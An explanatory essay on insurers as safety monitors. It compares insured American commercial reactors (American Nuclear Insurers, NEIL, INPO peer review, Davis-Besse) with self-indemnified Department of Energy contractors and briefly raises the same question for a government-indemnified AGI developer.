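# Losing the insurer as a safety monitor when the state self-insures its contractors

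## How an insurer can act as a safety monitor

In the United States, a company that owns a commercial power reactor must buy insurance against the harm an accident could do to the public. Its insurer sends engineers to inspect the plant and sets the premium partly based on what they find. A company that runs a nuclear plant for the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons complex, buys no such insurance because the government has promised to pay for the harm. No insurer has money at stake in the plant or sends inspectors, so the department's own staff check the work.

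Scholars disagree about how well insurers monitor, and so about whether the DOE arrangement loses anything useful. Insurers inspect closely in some lines of business, where accidents seem to fall, but in others they collect premiums and inspect very little. Insurers refuse to cover some dangers, and in those cases there is no monitoring to lose. The same question would arise if a government hired a company to build or run artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and promised to pay the company's liabilities.

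### Liability, indemnity and moral hazard

A firm is liable when the law requires it to compensate people it has harmed. If a plant releases radioactive material over a town, the residents can sue for their illnesses and for houses they can no longer live in. The prospect of paying those claims gives the firm a reason to spend money on safety.

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal liabilities. Insurers sell such promises, up to a fixed limit, for a yearly premium. DOE gives one free to its operating contractors, the companies and universities that run government-owned sites under contract. DOE buys no insurance to back the promise, so the government pays losses out of public funds, an arrangement called state self-insurance.

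Either kind of promise weakens the incentive to take care because someone else now bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that moral hazard grows with the amount of cover and is typically worse when the policy covers harm to other people. A driver with excellent medical insurance still wants to avoid a broken leg, but a firm whose insurer pays for strangers' injuries does not suffer those injuries itself. The firm may have other reasons to take care, since its own employees work inside the plant and it could lose its reputation and perhaps a contract.

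### The two tracks of the Price-Anderson Act

Both nuclear arrangements come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress wanted private companies to enter the nuclear business. According to the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents DOE contractors and so has a stake in the indemnity, Congress worried that a large accident would probably bankrupt a private firm and leave injured people with nothing. The Act therefore capped what firms could owe and arranged in advance for money to pay claims.

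The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and requires their owners to carry insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site with a large reactor must carry as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. The owners of all large reactors would share the cost of an accident that exceeded this coverage, up to a ceiling of about $16.3 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that pool the risk, sells the $500 million policies. It employs nuclear engineers, and according to Trout, their inspections help determine an "Engineering Rating Factor" that adjusts each plant's premium.

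DOE contractors are on the other track. According to the Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023), the department must indemnify anyone whose work under a DOE contract carries a risk of liability to the public and falls outside the NRC's insurance requirements. The track depends on whether a plant has an NRC licence or a DOE contract, not on how dangerous the work is, so two plants with similar hazards can be on different tracks.

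The promise to contractors now covers up to $16.6 billion for an accident inside the United States. The Department of Energy wrote in its *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) that it "self-insures" this risk. It pays no premiums and does not ask its contractors to carry nuclear liability insurance, partly because insurers mostly decline to sell it. Contractors run most of the department's laboratories, production plants and other sites, so the American government normally does its own nuclear work under this arrangement.

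On both tracks, the Act was meant to ensure that victims were compensated and to bring companies into the industry. Insurer inspections were a side effect on the commercial track, because an insurer that stood to lose $500 million wanted to know what it was covering.

### What an insurer can do about a risk

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) compared insurers with government regulators and concluded that the two do much of the same work. They list many tools that insurers use, and a condensed version of the article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives an example of most of them.

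An insurer first examines a firm during underwriting, when it decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. Applicants fill in lengthy questionnaires, and the insurer may also inspect hazardous sites. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how a landfill is built and filled. The insurer can then refuse cover, which can keep a firm out of business where the law or a lender requires insurance. If it accepts, it can make the cover conditional on a private safety code stricter than the law, and it can charge different customers different prices. American car insurers have often taken 20 percent off the premium of owners who fit Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars.

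A deductible leaves the policyholder to bear the first part of any loss, so they still have some reason to avoid it. Even a small deductible can change behaviour, though sceptics have a point when they call it a piece of missing insurance. After an accident the insurer investigates the claim and can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. Maintaining that threat takes little work, since the insurer needs to check closely only the applications of customers who later make a claim. Insurers also fund research that no single customer would pay for. The car insurance industry finances an institute that crash-tests new models, and it campaigned for compulsory airbags.

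Ben-Shahar and Logue give two main reasons why an insurer would want to reduce risk, even though its business depends on it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if there are fewer accidents. And before the sale, an insurer that spots a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. They write that insurance turns "the vague threat of liability into a concrete set of harm-reducing measures".

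They also think insurers have an information advantage over the state. A public agency often inspects only a small sample of what it regulates, and its staff earn the same whether or not they judge the danger correctly, while an insurer that misjudges it loses money. Prices are also more flexible than rules. A regulator orders every building to install sprinklers, while an insurer charges more for a building without them and lets the owner decide whether they are worth installing.

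The argument is strongest for cars, houses, consumer products and workplace injuries, which supply most of its examples. Insurers receive thousands of claims in these areas and soon learn which precautions work. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms, when insurers tied each employer's premium to its injury record. Insurers have no comparable stream of claims from reactor accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue also accept that an insurer's interests can diverge from the public's. In some lines of insurance, including cover against hacking, insurers have often done little monitoring.

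### The net regulatory effect

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, but it can also bring in someone to watch, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the model is simple and applies to any industry.

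Trout's analysis starts from an imaginary firm that pays in full for all the harm it does, knows the odds, and reasons perfectly. Such a firm already takes the right amount of care, so an insurer could not improve on that and could easily make it worse. Real firms fall short, and Trout lists several reasons. A firm may own too little to pay for the worst accident it could cause, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. It may expect the government to rescue it. Its managers may be overconfident, expect to have moved on before anything goes wrong, or be racing a competitor. The further a firm's care falls short, the more room an insurer has to improve it. Insurance cover itself reduces care further, the insurer's monitoring increases it, and the net effect is the difference between the two.

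By this reasoning, an insurer is most useful where the possible accident is rare, very large and harmful to outsiders. Customers will punish the maker of a faulty power tool by buying from competitors, but the people living downwind of a plant cannot do this because they are not its customers.

An insurer may not do all the safety monitoring it could. Trout finds that specialists do better than general insurers, and that mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they cover, do best. Competition can discourage insurers from spending money to make a customer safer, because a rival may then win that customer with a lower quote. Liability insurers can also reduce their losses without reducing harm, by helping customers win lawsuits or avoid leaving evidence of their mistakes.

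Trout ranks national compensation funds last. One example is the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout expects such a fund to produce the worst moral hazard and no regulatory effect, and considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A free indemnity has the same weakness, and contractors don't pay even a tax for it. But Trout argues mainly from theory and other people's case studies, and doesn't try to measure the size of any of these effects.

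### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm runs a plant with a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm to other people. A precaution costing $3 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so society as a whole would gain from the precaution.

The firm owns $200 million in assets and has no insurance, so it cannot lose more than $200 million, whatever a court awards. Its victims would not be compensated for the other $800 million. The firm's own expected loss is therefore $2 million a year. The precaution costs $3 million and would reduce that loss by only $1 million, so the firm declines it.

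Suppose the law now requires the firm to carry $500 million of cover. An insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out will set a premium of $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so the precaution saves the firm $2.5 million in premiums. The firm also keeps the earlier saving of $1 million, because its assets are still exposed to the part of the loss above $500 million. The total saving is $3.5 million, so the firm takes the precaution.

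If the government instead indemnifies the firm in full at no charge, the firm has no expected losses of its own, so spending the $3 million on the precaution would not save it any money.

| Arrangement | Firm's yearly cost without the precaution | Firm's yearly cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2 million | $4 million | Declines |
| $500 million of cover, priced by what the insurer observes | $7 million | $6.5 million | Accepts |
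| $500 million of cover at a flat price | $7 million | $9 million | Declines |
| Full indemnity at no charge | $0 | $3 million | Declines |

*Each cost adds up the premium, the precaution and the expected loss of the firm's own assets.*

The result depends on the insurer being able to observe whether the firm takes the precaution. The flat-price row shows what happens when the insurer cannot observe this or does not check. It must then charge $5 million either way, so the firm saves only the $1 million it would have saved with no insurance, and again declines to take the precaution.

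An insurer may find it hard to observe how risky a plant is. A plant with a 1% yearly risk has an accident once a century on average, and one with a 0.5% risk has one every two centuries. Decades without an accident would barely distinguish them, so the insurer has to judge from the engineering, which means sending people who understand the plant. Trout reports that insurers build models of how an accident would unfold when claims data are scarce, but usually only where the possible loss is big enough to justify the expense.

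The firm's saving is half a percent of the sum of its cover and its own assets, so it would still decline with less than $400 million of cover. The firm would never choose to be insured, because it expects to lose $2 million a year without insurance and would pay at least $6.5 million with it. Trout draws the same conclusion about judgment-proof firms in general, which is why insurance for them usually has to be compulsory.

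The result is less sensitive to the other assumptions, but they still matter. They are that the firm cares only about expected money, that the insurer adds nothing for overheads, profit or the cost of inspecting, that the courts make the firm answer for all the harm as far as its cover and assets allow, and that there are no fines. In practice DOE can fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and a fine of more than $3 million a year for skipping the precaution would change the indemnified firm's decision if it was sure to be imposed. So would a government fee for the indemnity that fell by more than $3 million when inspectors found the precaution in place. A public monitor could therefore give the firm the same incentive as an insurer, but governments seldom charge according to risk. Trout cites the long pricing troubles of the federal flood insurance programme as an example.

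### Five questions to put to every case

The example depends on a few facts about the monitor, and one can ask about them wherever someone else pays for a firm's accidents.

1. Who pays? A party with its own money at stake has a reason to look, and the more it stands to lose, the more looking is worth its while. When the government pays, the bill goes to taxpayers, who are in no position to inspect anything.

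2. Who inspects? It may be the payer's own engineers, a public regulator or another firm in the same industry. Sometimes it is nobody, and the payer relies on a questionnaire.

3. Do the findings change the price? If a bad inspection report leaves the firm paying what it paid before, the firm is in the flat-price row of the table, unless the inspector has some other way to make it act.

4. Can the monitor stop the work? An insurer can withdraw its cover, which closes a plant only if the plant may not run without it. A government inspector may have the power to order a shutdown, or may only be able to write to someone who does.

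5. Whom does the monitor depend on? An insurer lives on premiums from the firms it inspects and can lose them to a more lenient competitor. A government inspector may answer to the same department that needs the plant to keep running.

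## Commercial reactors: the insurance pool that inspects them

The insurance pool that covers American commercial reactors is a little older than the law that requires the insurance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the nuclear business to private companies, which soon asked insurers for liability policies of $50 million to $100 million. Butler recalled in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, written for actuaries around 1959, that even a $10 million policy had been a major undertaking. Butler guessed that American and foreign insurers together would have offered no more than $20 million for any one risk.

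The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power, appointed a group of insurance executives to study the problem, and they concluded that insurers would have to pool their money. In the spring of 1956 the industry set up two pools, one for shareholder-owned insurers and one for mutuals. Within about three years the pools had 246 members and offered $60 million of cover per plant. Members had to place all their severe nuclear risks with their pool. Earlier pools, which had let members keep the risks they wanted and hand over the rest, had lost money.

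Nobody knew what a reactor accident would cost. According to Butler, a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers therefore welcomed a government indemnity for losses above the $60 million they would cover, and objected only to the government competing with them below that amount.

The Price-Anderson Act, enacted in September 1957, required owners of large reactors to buy all the cover on the market, so whatever the pools offered became the legal minimum. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) describe another feature that insurers value: one policy covers everyone who might be liable for an accident, including, say, the maker of a faulty pump. Suppliers don't each need a huge policy of their own, and insurers can commit their capacity to the plant itself. This account comes from *The Price-Anderson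 Act*, a report to Congress that relies on the insurers for much of its insurance chapter.

The shareholders' pool took the name American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) in the late 1970s. It had 23 member companies in 2019, down from 58 in 1998. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the members kept 66 percent of the exposure under each liability policy, up from 31 percent in 1998, and passed the rest to other insurers.

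### The cover and its price

The first layer has been $500 million since January 2024. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Premiums for additional reactors at a site are discounted because the reactors share the same $500 million.

After inflation, though, the insurers' stake was smaller in 2019 than when the pool started six decades earlier. Arceneaux and colleagues convert the original $60 million limit into about $546 million in 2019 dollars, while the limit that year was $450 million.

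ANI's underwriters rely on judgment because there have been so few accidents. They consider the reactor's type, use, containment and operating record, but its size and location usually affect the premium most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, and an owner can do little about size or location once the plant is built.

ANI also sells a policy that covers claims for radiation injuries to workers, such as a claim by a contractor's employee against the plant's owner. In 2019 this policy cost a flat $67,000 per reactor. ANI inspects how plants protect their workers, but the price does not depend on what it finds.

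### From an inspection to a recommendation

ANI's review starts before a plant opens. Seth Breitmaier, who directs part of ANI's engineering work, described the process in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW. Engineers, underwriters and claims staff examine a new project together, which can take months if earlier users left contamination on the site. ANI can turn a project down, and it does not cover reactors that operate under DOE's authority.

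After that, ANI inspects the plant periodically. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, ANI's staff include engineers, people with a background in nuclear operations, and health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation. Breitmaier said they look at how the plant monitors groundwater and the radioactive material it releases, how it handles and ships waste, and whether it is ready for a fire or an emergency. For the workers' policy they check training, contamination control and the measurement of each person's radiation dose.

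Breitmaier said this work is meant to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend any that come. Groundwater monitoring serves both aims, because regular well samples can reveal a leak early and can help show in court that a neighbour's illness had another cause. Arceneaux and colleagues report that most claims come from workers, or from members of the public who blame routine releases within the legal limits. Some recent claims concerned exposures in the 1960s. An insurer facing such claims wants good records whether or not they make anyone safer. Trout identified this weakness in liability insurers generally, although at a nuclear plant the same records often help with both safety and legal defence.

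When the inspectors find a weakness, they can issue a formal recommendation and check on it at later visits. ANI classes a serious recommendation as "rated", which means it counts against the plant when ANI sets the premium. A "pending" recommendation does not affect the premium yet but could later.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electric utility, insures its three nuclear plants with ANI. In 2015 ANI recommended that TVA's Sequoyah plant set up a programme to monitor the drains that reveal leaks from the spent-fuel storage pool. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Groundwater at TVA Nuclear Plants* (2022) reports that ANI found no progress when it checked again in 2021, and that the open recommendation still counted in the plant's rating.

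ANI's other recommendation, also from 2015, was for the Watts Bar plant to start inspecting the inside of its refuelling water tanks. TVA took some action over the next year, but ANI was not satisfied, and the recommendation was still affecting the plant's rating in 2020. ANI later moved it to "pending" because TVA had engaged more closely with the insurer and supplied further responses. This helped improve the rating, although TVA still had no plans to carry out the inspections until after 2025.

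The inspector general's intervention brought quicker results at Sequoyah. After seeing the draft report, TVA's managers said they had already improved sampling and record-keeping for the drains. Most findings had not needed intervention. Of 120 groundwater issues that ANI and other reviewers had raised, 89 were resolved or needed no further action, and nearly all the rest were on schedule.

An earlier review, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Nuclear Groundwater Protection Program* (2014), was harsher. It found that some plants had still not fixed weaknesses that outside reviewers, including ANI, had pointed out as early as 2008. TVA had no formal process for following up outside advice. It had also left open a problem at all three plants that was raised by a trade association, a research institute and a consultant, none of which set its premium. These reports cover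 only groundwater at one utility, and a government-owned utility may care less about its insurance bill than a private company would. Even so, they show that an owner can leave an insurer's recommendation open for years and pay the surcharge.

### The Engineering Rating Factor

According to the TVA inspector general, ANI recalculates each plant's Engineering Rating Factor every year from the latest three years of data and uses it to redistribute premiums among plants. Rated recommendations are one of the factor's several components.

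ANI's pricing takes into account a plant's operating record, including releases to the environment, abnormal events and performance with its regulator, the NRC. ANI compares each reactor with all the others it insures, then applies a credit or a charge. The price therefore partly reflects the NRC's judgment rather than ANI's own. That could still be useful, since an owner might ignore mild criticism from the NRC but notice a higher bill.

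Published descriptions of the factor do not give its formula or the largest adjustment it can make. The best available figure comes from a TVA insurance employee, who told the inspector general that a rated recommendation generally adds $40,000 to $90,000 a year to premiums. That is about 3 to 6 percent of the average site premium.

A surcharge of this size could persuade an owner to adopt a new checklist or take extra samples, but avoiding it would hardly cover the cost of new equipment. In the previous section's example, the firm accepted a $3 million precaution because it cut the premium by $2.5 million a year. An average reactor site's whole premium is only $1.5 million, so an owner needs some reason besides ANI's prices to take expensive precautions.

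### The refund after ten years

ANI returns much of the premium if the industry has few claims. About 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve fund that can be spent only on claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years the reactor's owner gets back part of that money. The rest of the premium pays for inspections, administration, taxes, commissions and the insurers' profit.

Arceneaux and colleagues show that reactor owners got back 21.5 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 1989 and about 92 percent of those they paid in 2008.

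The refund also shrinks the penalty for a bad inspection. The table shows one year's premium at a hypothetical site, first with no rated recommendations and then with one that adds $65,000, the middle of the range TVA's employee gave.

| | No rated recommendation | One rated recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Premium paid | $1,500,000 | $1,565,000 |
| Share placed in the reserve fund (75%) | $1,125,000 | $1,173,750 |
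| Refund ten years later (92% of that share) | $1,035,000 | $1,079,850 |
| Premium less refund | $465,000 | $485,150 |

*Illustrative figures. They assume that the surcharge enters the reserve fund in the same proportion as the rest of the premium.*

The owner pays a surcharge of $65,000 but eventually gets almost $45,000 of it back, so the net cost is about $20,000. Because the refund comes later, the surcharge would cost the equivalent of about $37,000 today at 5 percent interest.

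An owner's refund depends on the whole industry's claims, and a plant with a poor record gets back the same percentage as one with a good record. Under the standard policy, insurers total all reserve premiums ever paid and subtract claims and past refunds. They divide the remainder among the latest ten years in proportion to each year's premiums, and refund the oldest year's share.

Suppose the industry pays $80 million into the fund every year and has no claims. The fund holds $800 million, and each year's refund is $80 million. If an accident then uses up one site's $500 million of cover, the fund drops to $300 million and the next refund to $30 million. The one after that would be $35 million, and refunds would slowly recover. The site that had the accident might contribute about 1.4 percent of the fund's income, so it would bear only about that share of the lost refunds. The plan gives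 owners a shared interest in avoiding accidents but gives each very little extra reason to take care at its own plant.

It also means the insurers have less of their own money at stake than the policy limit implies. Between 2009 and 2017 owners paid about $640 million in reserve premiums that had not yet come up for refund. Some of it was needed for claims already made, but the fund could probably have paid most of a full $450 million loss. The insurers would still have lost investment income from the fund, which they keep and which provides around half of what they earn from nuclear cover. A second large accident soon afterwards would have cost them far more.

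### The power to suspend cover

Insurers have a stronger tool than the surcharge. The NRC includes a standard policy in section 140.91 of its regulations as an example of acceptable cover, but does not endorse the terms that concern only insurers and their customers. The text still refers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, so current policies may differ.

The standard policy lets insurers inspect the plant, and any of the owner's records that bear on the insurance, at any time. If their representative finds a condition he believes is "unduly dangerous", he can ask the owner to correct it without delay. If the owner does not comply, the insurers can suspend cover, without a court order or the regulator's consent, by sending notice to the owner and the regulator. The suspension takes effect at midnight at the end of the regulator's next business day after it receives the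 notice, and lasts until the insurers confirm in writing that the danger is gone.

The owner would then be in serious trouble, because it must have cover to run a large reactor and no other American pool sells it. The NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* lets an owner rely on its own resources instead of insurance, but finding $500 million in a day or two would be difficult. The same regulations deal separately with owners that fail to maintain their cover. An insurer can therefore quickly put an owner in breach of the NRC's rules, but it cannot shut the reactor down itself. The NRC must decide what to do.

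The power to suspend cover is meant for urgent dangers. ANI left the TVA recommendations open for seven years and used no sanction stronger than the premium. Suspending cover over a missing drain-monitoring programme would endanger a whole region's electricity supply, so neither the owner nor the regulator would be likely to believe an insurer that threatened it. Short of suspension, the insurer seems to have little to use beyond a modest surcharge and persuasion.

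ANI does not risk losing a customer to a more lenient competitor, because a reactor owner who dislikes its inspectors cannot buy the required policy anywhere else.

### How much safety the insurer adds

It is hard to tell whether inspections by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) have made reactors safer, because the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, also inspect them. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's visits as a supplement to theirs. ANI keeps in touch with both to avoid repeating their work.

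ANI's contribution may be easiest to find where it has a particular reason to inspect. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, a 1978 conference paper, explains that the pool was originally meant to pay for major accidents but had come to see workers' routine exposure as an increasingly realistic source of claims. The pool's inspectors concentrated on plants' programmes and management to complement the regulator's inspections. ANI could therefore plausibly have helped to reduce workers' doses, even if it did little to prevent a meltdown.

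*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) is the most direct attempt to connect insurance with safety. Gudgel traced the history of the Price-Anderson Act and compared premiums for liability and property insurance with key measures of nuclear safety. Gudgel reports a relationship between the premiums and the safety measures, as one would expect if insurers were monitoring well.

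This relationship cannot show that insurers caused the improvement. Plants may have become safer for other reasons and then earned lower premiums. This is more likely because ANI uses a plant's regulatory record to set its premium, so a good NRC record can lower the premium even if ANI's inspectors contributed nothing to safety. Researchers also cannot compare insured reactors with similar uninsured ones, because every large commercial reactor in the country must carry the insurance.

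The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island doesn't settle the question either, because one accident in more than six decades is too few to judge inspectors by. The plant was insured, and the pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers' response is more informative. Arceneaux and colleagues note that the pools raised the amount of cover afterwards and that prices rose "only modestly". They present this as a sign of a stable market, which it was for buyers. But prices that changed so little after the worst accident in the industry's history are probably not a very sensitive guide to danger.

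### Losses above the first layer

Another objection is that ANI stops paying at $500 million and so has no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeds that amount. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a release that would do $10 billion of harm. The probability is the NRC's benchmark for the most dangerous kind of release, and the $10 billion is hypothetical. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but ANI would expect to pay only $5,000 of it. A precaution that halved the chance would be worth $50,000 a year to society and $2,500 to ANI.

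Critics of the Price-Anderson Act make a similar point about the owners. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute in 2002, argued that the Act had largely removed individual operators' liability for accident damage outside the plant. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, goes further and argues that capping liability and pooling everyone's risk leaves an operator with no incentive to consider the dangers particular to its own plant.

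That claim is nearly true for losses above $500 million, which all reactor owners would share through premiums charged after the accident. It is too strong for the first layer, where a plant's location, size and record all affect its premium. An owner could also lose a very expensive reactor, even in an accident that causes no damage off site.

Many measures that prevent a $10 billion accident also prevent a $500 million one, so the insurer gains from them, though it captures only part of the benefit. It gains nothing from a measure that would reduce a $10 billion accident to a $2 billion one, because it would pay up to its $500 million cap either way. The case for relying on an insurer is therefore weakest for precautions that only limit the size of a catastrophe, and the public depends on the NRC to require them.

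## Reactor owners who insure and inspect one another

When an accident costs more than the $500 million covered by a site's own policy, every owner of a large reactor owes a charge called a retrospective premium. The owner whose reactor failed pays at the same rate as everyone else. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer of coverage as an industry "self-insurance system". The owners also have a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, and an institute that sends their staff to inspect one another's plants.

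### The second layer

According to the NRC, owners can owe up to about $158 million per reactor. Ninety-five reactors take part, of which 94 are operating and one is a closed unit at San Onofre in California. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners can owe up to 5 percent more.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: the site's own policy | | $0.50 billion |
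| Second layer: retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

If the second layer runs out, Congress must decide whether to provide disaster relief.

The NRC's regulations include a master policy for the second layer, eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*. It divides the loss in proportion to the most each reactor can owe and gives owners at least 60 days to pay. If an owner defaults, the insurers that collect the money cover a small part of the gap. The published version, which has old dollar figures, limits their share to about $23 million for one accident.

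The reactor in the previous section's example had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The first layer would pay $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If all the reactors were equally dangerous, the owner of one would pay an average of $1,000 a year for accidents at its own reactor and $94,000 a year for accidents at the others.

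The second layer therefore gives this owner almost no reason to take more care at its own reactor, since halving the danger there would save it $500 a year. It has far more reason to worry about the other 94 reactors, but the $94,000 a year at stake would hardly pay for one engineer to visit them, and the retrospective premium does not vary with what an inspector finds.

### The owners' mutual

Owners have more at stake in the plants themselves. The NRC requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident. It added this rule after Three Mile Island because it feared owners could not afford the clean-up. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the reactor owners' mutual, sells this cover. NEIL also insures owners against the cost of long outages.

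NEIL has more reason to inspect reactors than a liability insurer does, because it insures the plant itself and would lose heavily from a meltdown even if nobody outside were hurt. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor but cost the liability pools fairly little, because so little radiation escaped.

AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, reported in 2022 that NEIL had a specialised loss-prevention department, supported by staff and contract nuclear engineers. The terms they work under are public for at least one plant, the two-reactor South Texas Project, whose policies Wilson (2002) sent to the NRC in *Nuclear Insurance Protection*. The main policy cost $1,323,600 a year for $500 million of cover, and two others added $2.25 billion.

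The main policy lets NEIL inspect the plant at any reasonable time but does not require it to. If a NEIL representative finds a dangerous machine or vessel, they can ask the owner to take it out of service immediately. NEIL also has its own standards for staff qualifications, operation and maintenance, and can ask the owner to correct any failure to meet them.

If the owner refuses, NEIL can immediately stop covering accidents that result from the refusal, while the rest of the policy stays in force. This narrower sanction suits an ordinary maintenance dispute better than ANI's power to suspend an owner's liability cover. NEIL's board can also cancel the whole policy with 60 days' notice, and the owner would have nowhere else to buy the cover the NRC requires.

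When losses are too large for its reserves, NEIL can charge its members a retrospective premium. The South Texas policy capped this at five times the annual premium, or $6.6 million. By 2022 the cap was ten times the annual premium, according to AM Best, and NEIL had never charged a retrospective premium. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay. NEIL can also suspend its normal distributions to them.

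Each member's share of such a call is proportional to its premium. So if NEIL charges more to cover a badly run plant, that plant's owner also pays more towards other plants' accidents. The South Texas policy does not show how NEIL set the premium, so it is hard to know how much an inspection changes the price.

American Nuclear Insurers runs a pool that reinsures some of NEIL's property cover, so outside insurers share the members' risk and also stand to lose money if NEIL misjudges it.

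### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. INPO does not sell insurance. All companies that operate commercial reactors in the United States belong to it, and their dues supply most of its budget, which was $81.6 million in 2007.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to inspect each plant, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who know the work and take ideas back to their own plants. They examine operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection, and they watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. They also judge the plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first in practice.

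INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). It tells the chief executive the rating in private, and later teams check whether the company has fixed the weaknesses found earlier. If a company will not cooperate, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

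NEIL, the insurer, learns of INPO's findings in two ways. First, NEIL's members have authorised it to read their evaluation reports at INPO's office, where it looks for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. INPO does not mention a formula for converting ratings into premiums. Second, the South Texas policy lapses automatically if INPO suspends the owner and the owner fails to tell NEIL within five business days. An owner that reports its suspension keeps its cover for the moment, but NEIL then knows that the other owners have lost confidence in that owner.

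### Peer pressure

INPO cannot close a plant, so it has to persuade owners. The best-known study of how it does this is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes at length. Rees's title comes from a speech in which Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that every licensed owner was a hostage of every other. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all reactors, and the country had other ways to make electricity. That risk gave owners a much larger stake in one another's safety than the retrospective premium did.

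Each year INPO's president gathered the chief executives and showed them the latest ratings, company by company. One executive told Rees that those with the best rating would "puff up" and smile, while those with fours and fives grew uneasy during a frank discussion of their problems. He called the practice "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because executives are proud and competitive.

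Embarrassment was slow to work at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found managers unwilling to enforce standards and little support for change from head office. A year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation was still poor. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant improved. The NRC had by then shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, so INPO was not the only source of pressure.

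### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, discovered a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid and eaten into the steel. Nuclear Engineering International described a hole about 4 by 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep, reaching down to the thin stainless steel liner. Only the liner was still holding back the water. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

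NRC staff had seen several warning signs. According to *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), notes from the agency's internal review, they knew there was boric acid on the lid but did not inspect it. The senior inspector stationed at the plant had seen a report about the acid. Neither resident inspector had training on boric acid, and the agency did not treat a build-up as a safety issue.

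By the autumn of 2001, cracks had turned up at other plants of the same design, and NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to keep it running until refuelling in March. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the NRC shelved the order and accepted a date in mid-February. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that the agency's inspector general later found that senior officials had held back partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances.

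FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. It later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency between September and November 2001.

INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse are confidential, so outsiders do not know what its teams noticed. NRC inspectors found signs of corrosion from at least 1998, and on INPO's usual schedule a team would have visited at least once between then and the discovery. INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the lowest rating, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive one while the acid was eating through the lid, although the rating exists for plants whose safety margin has shrunk substantially.

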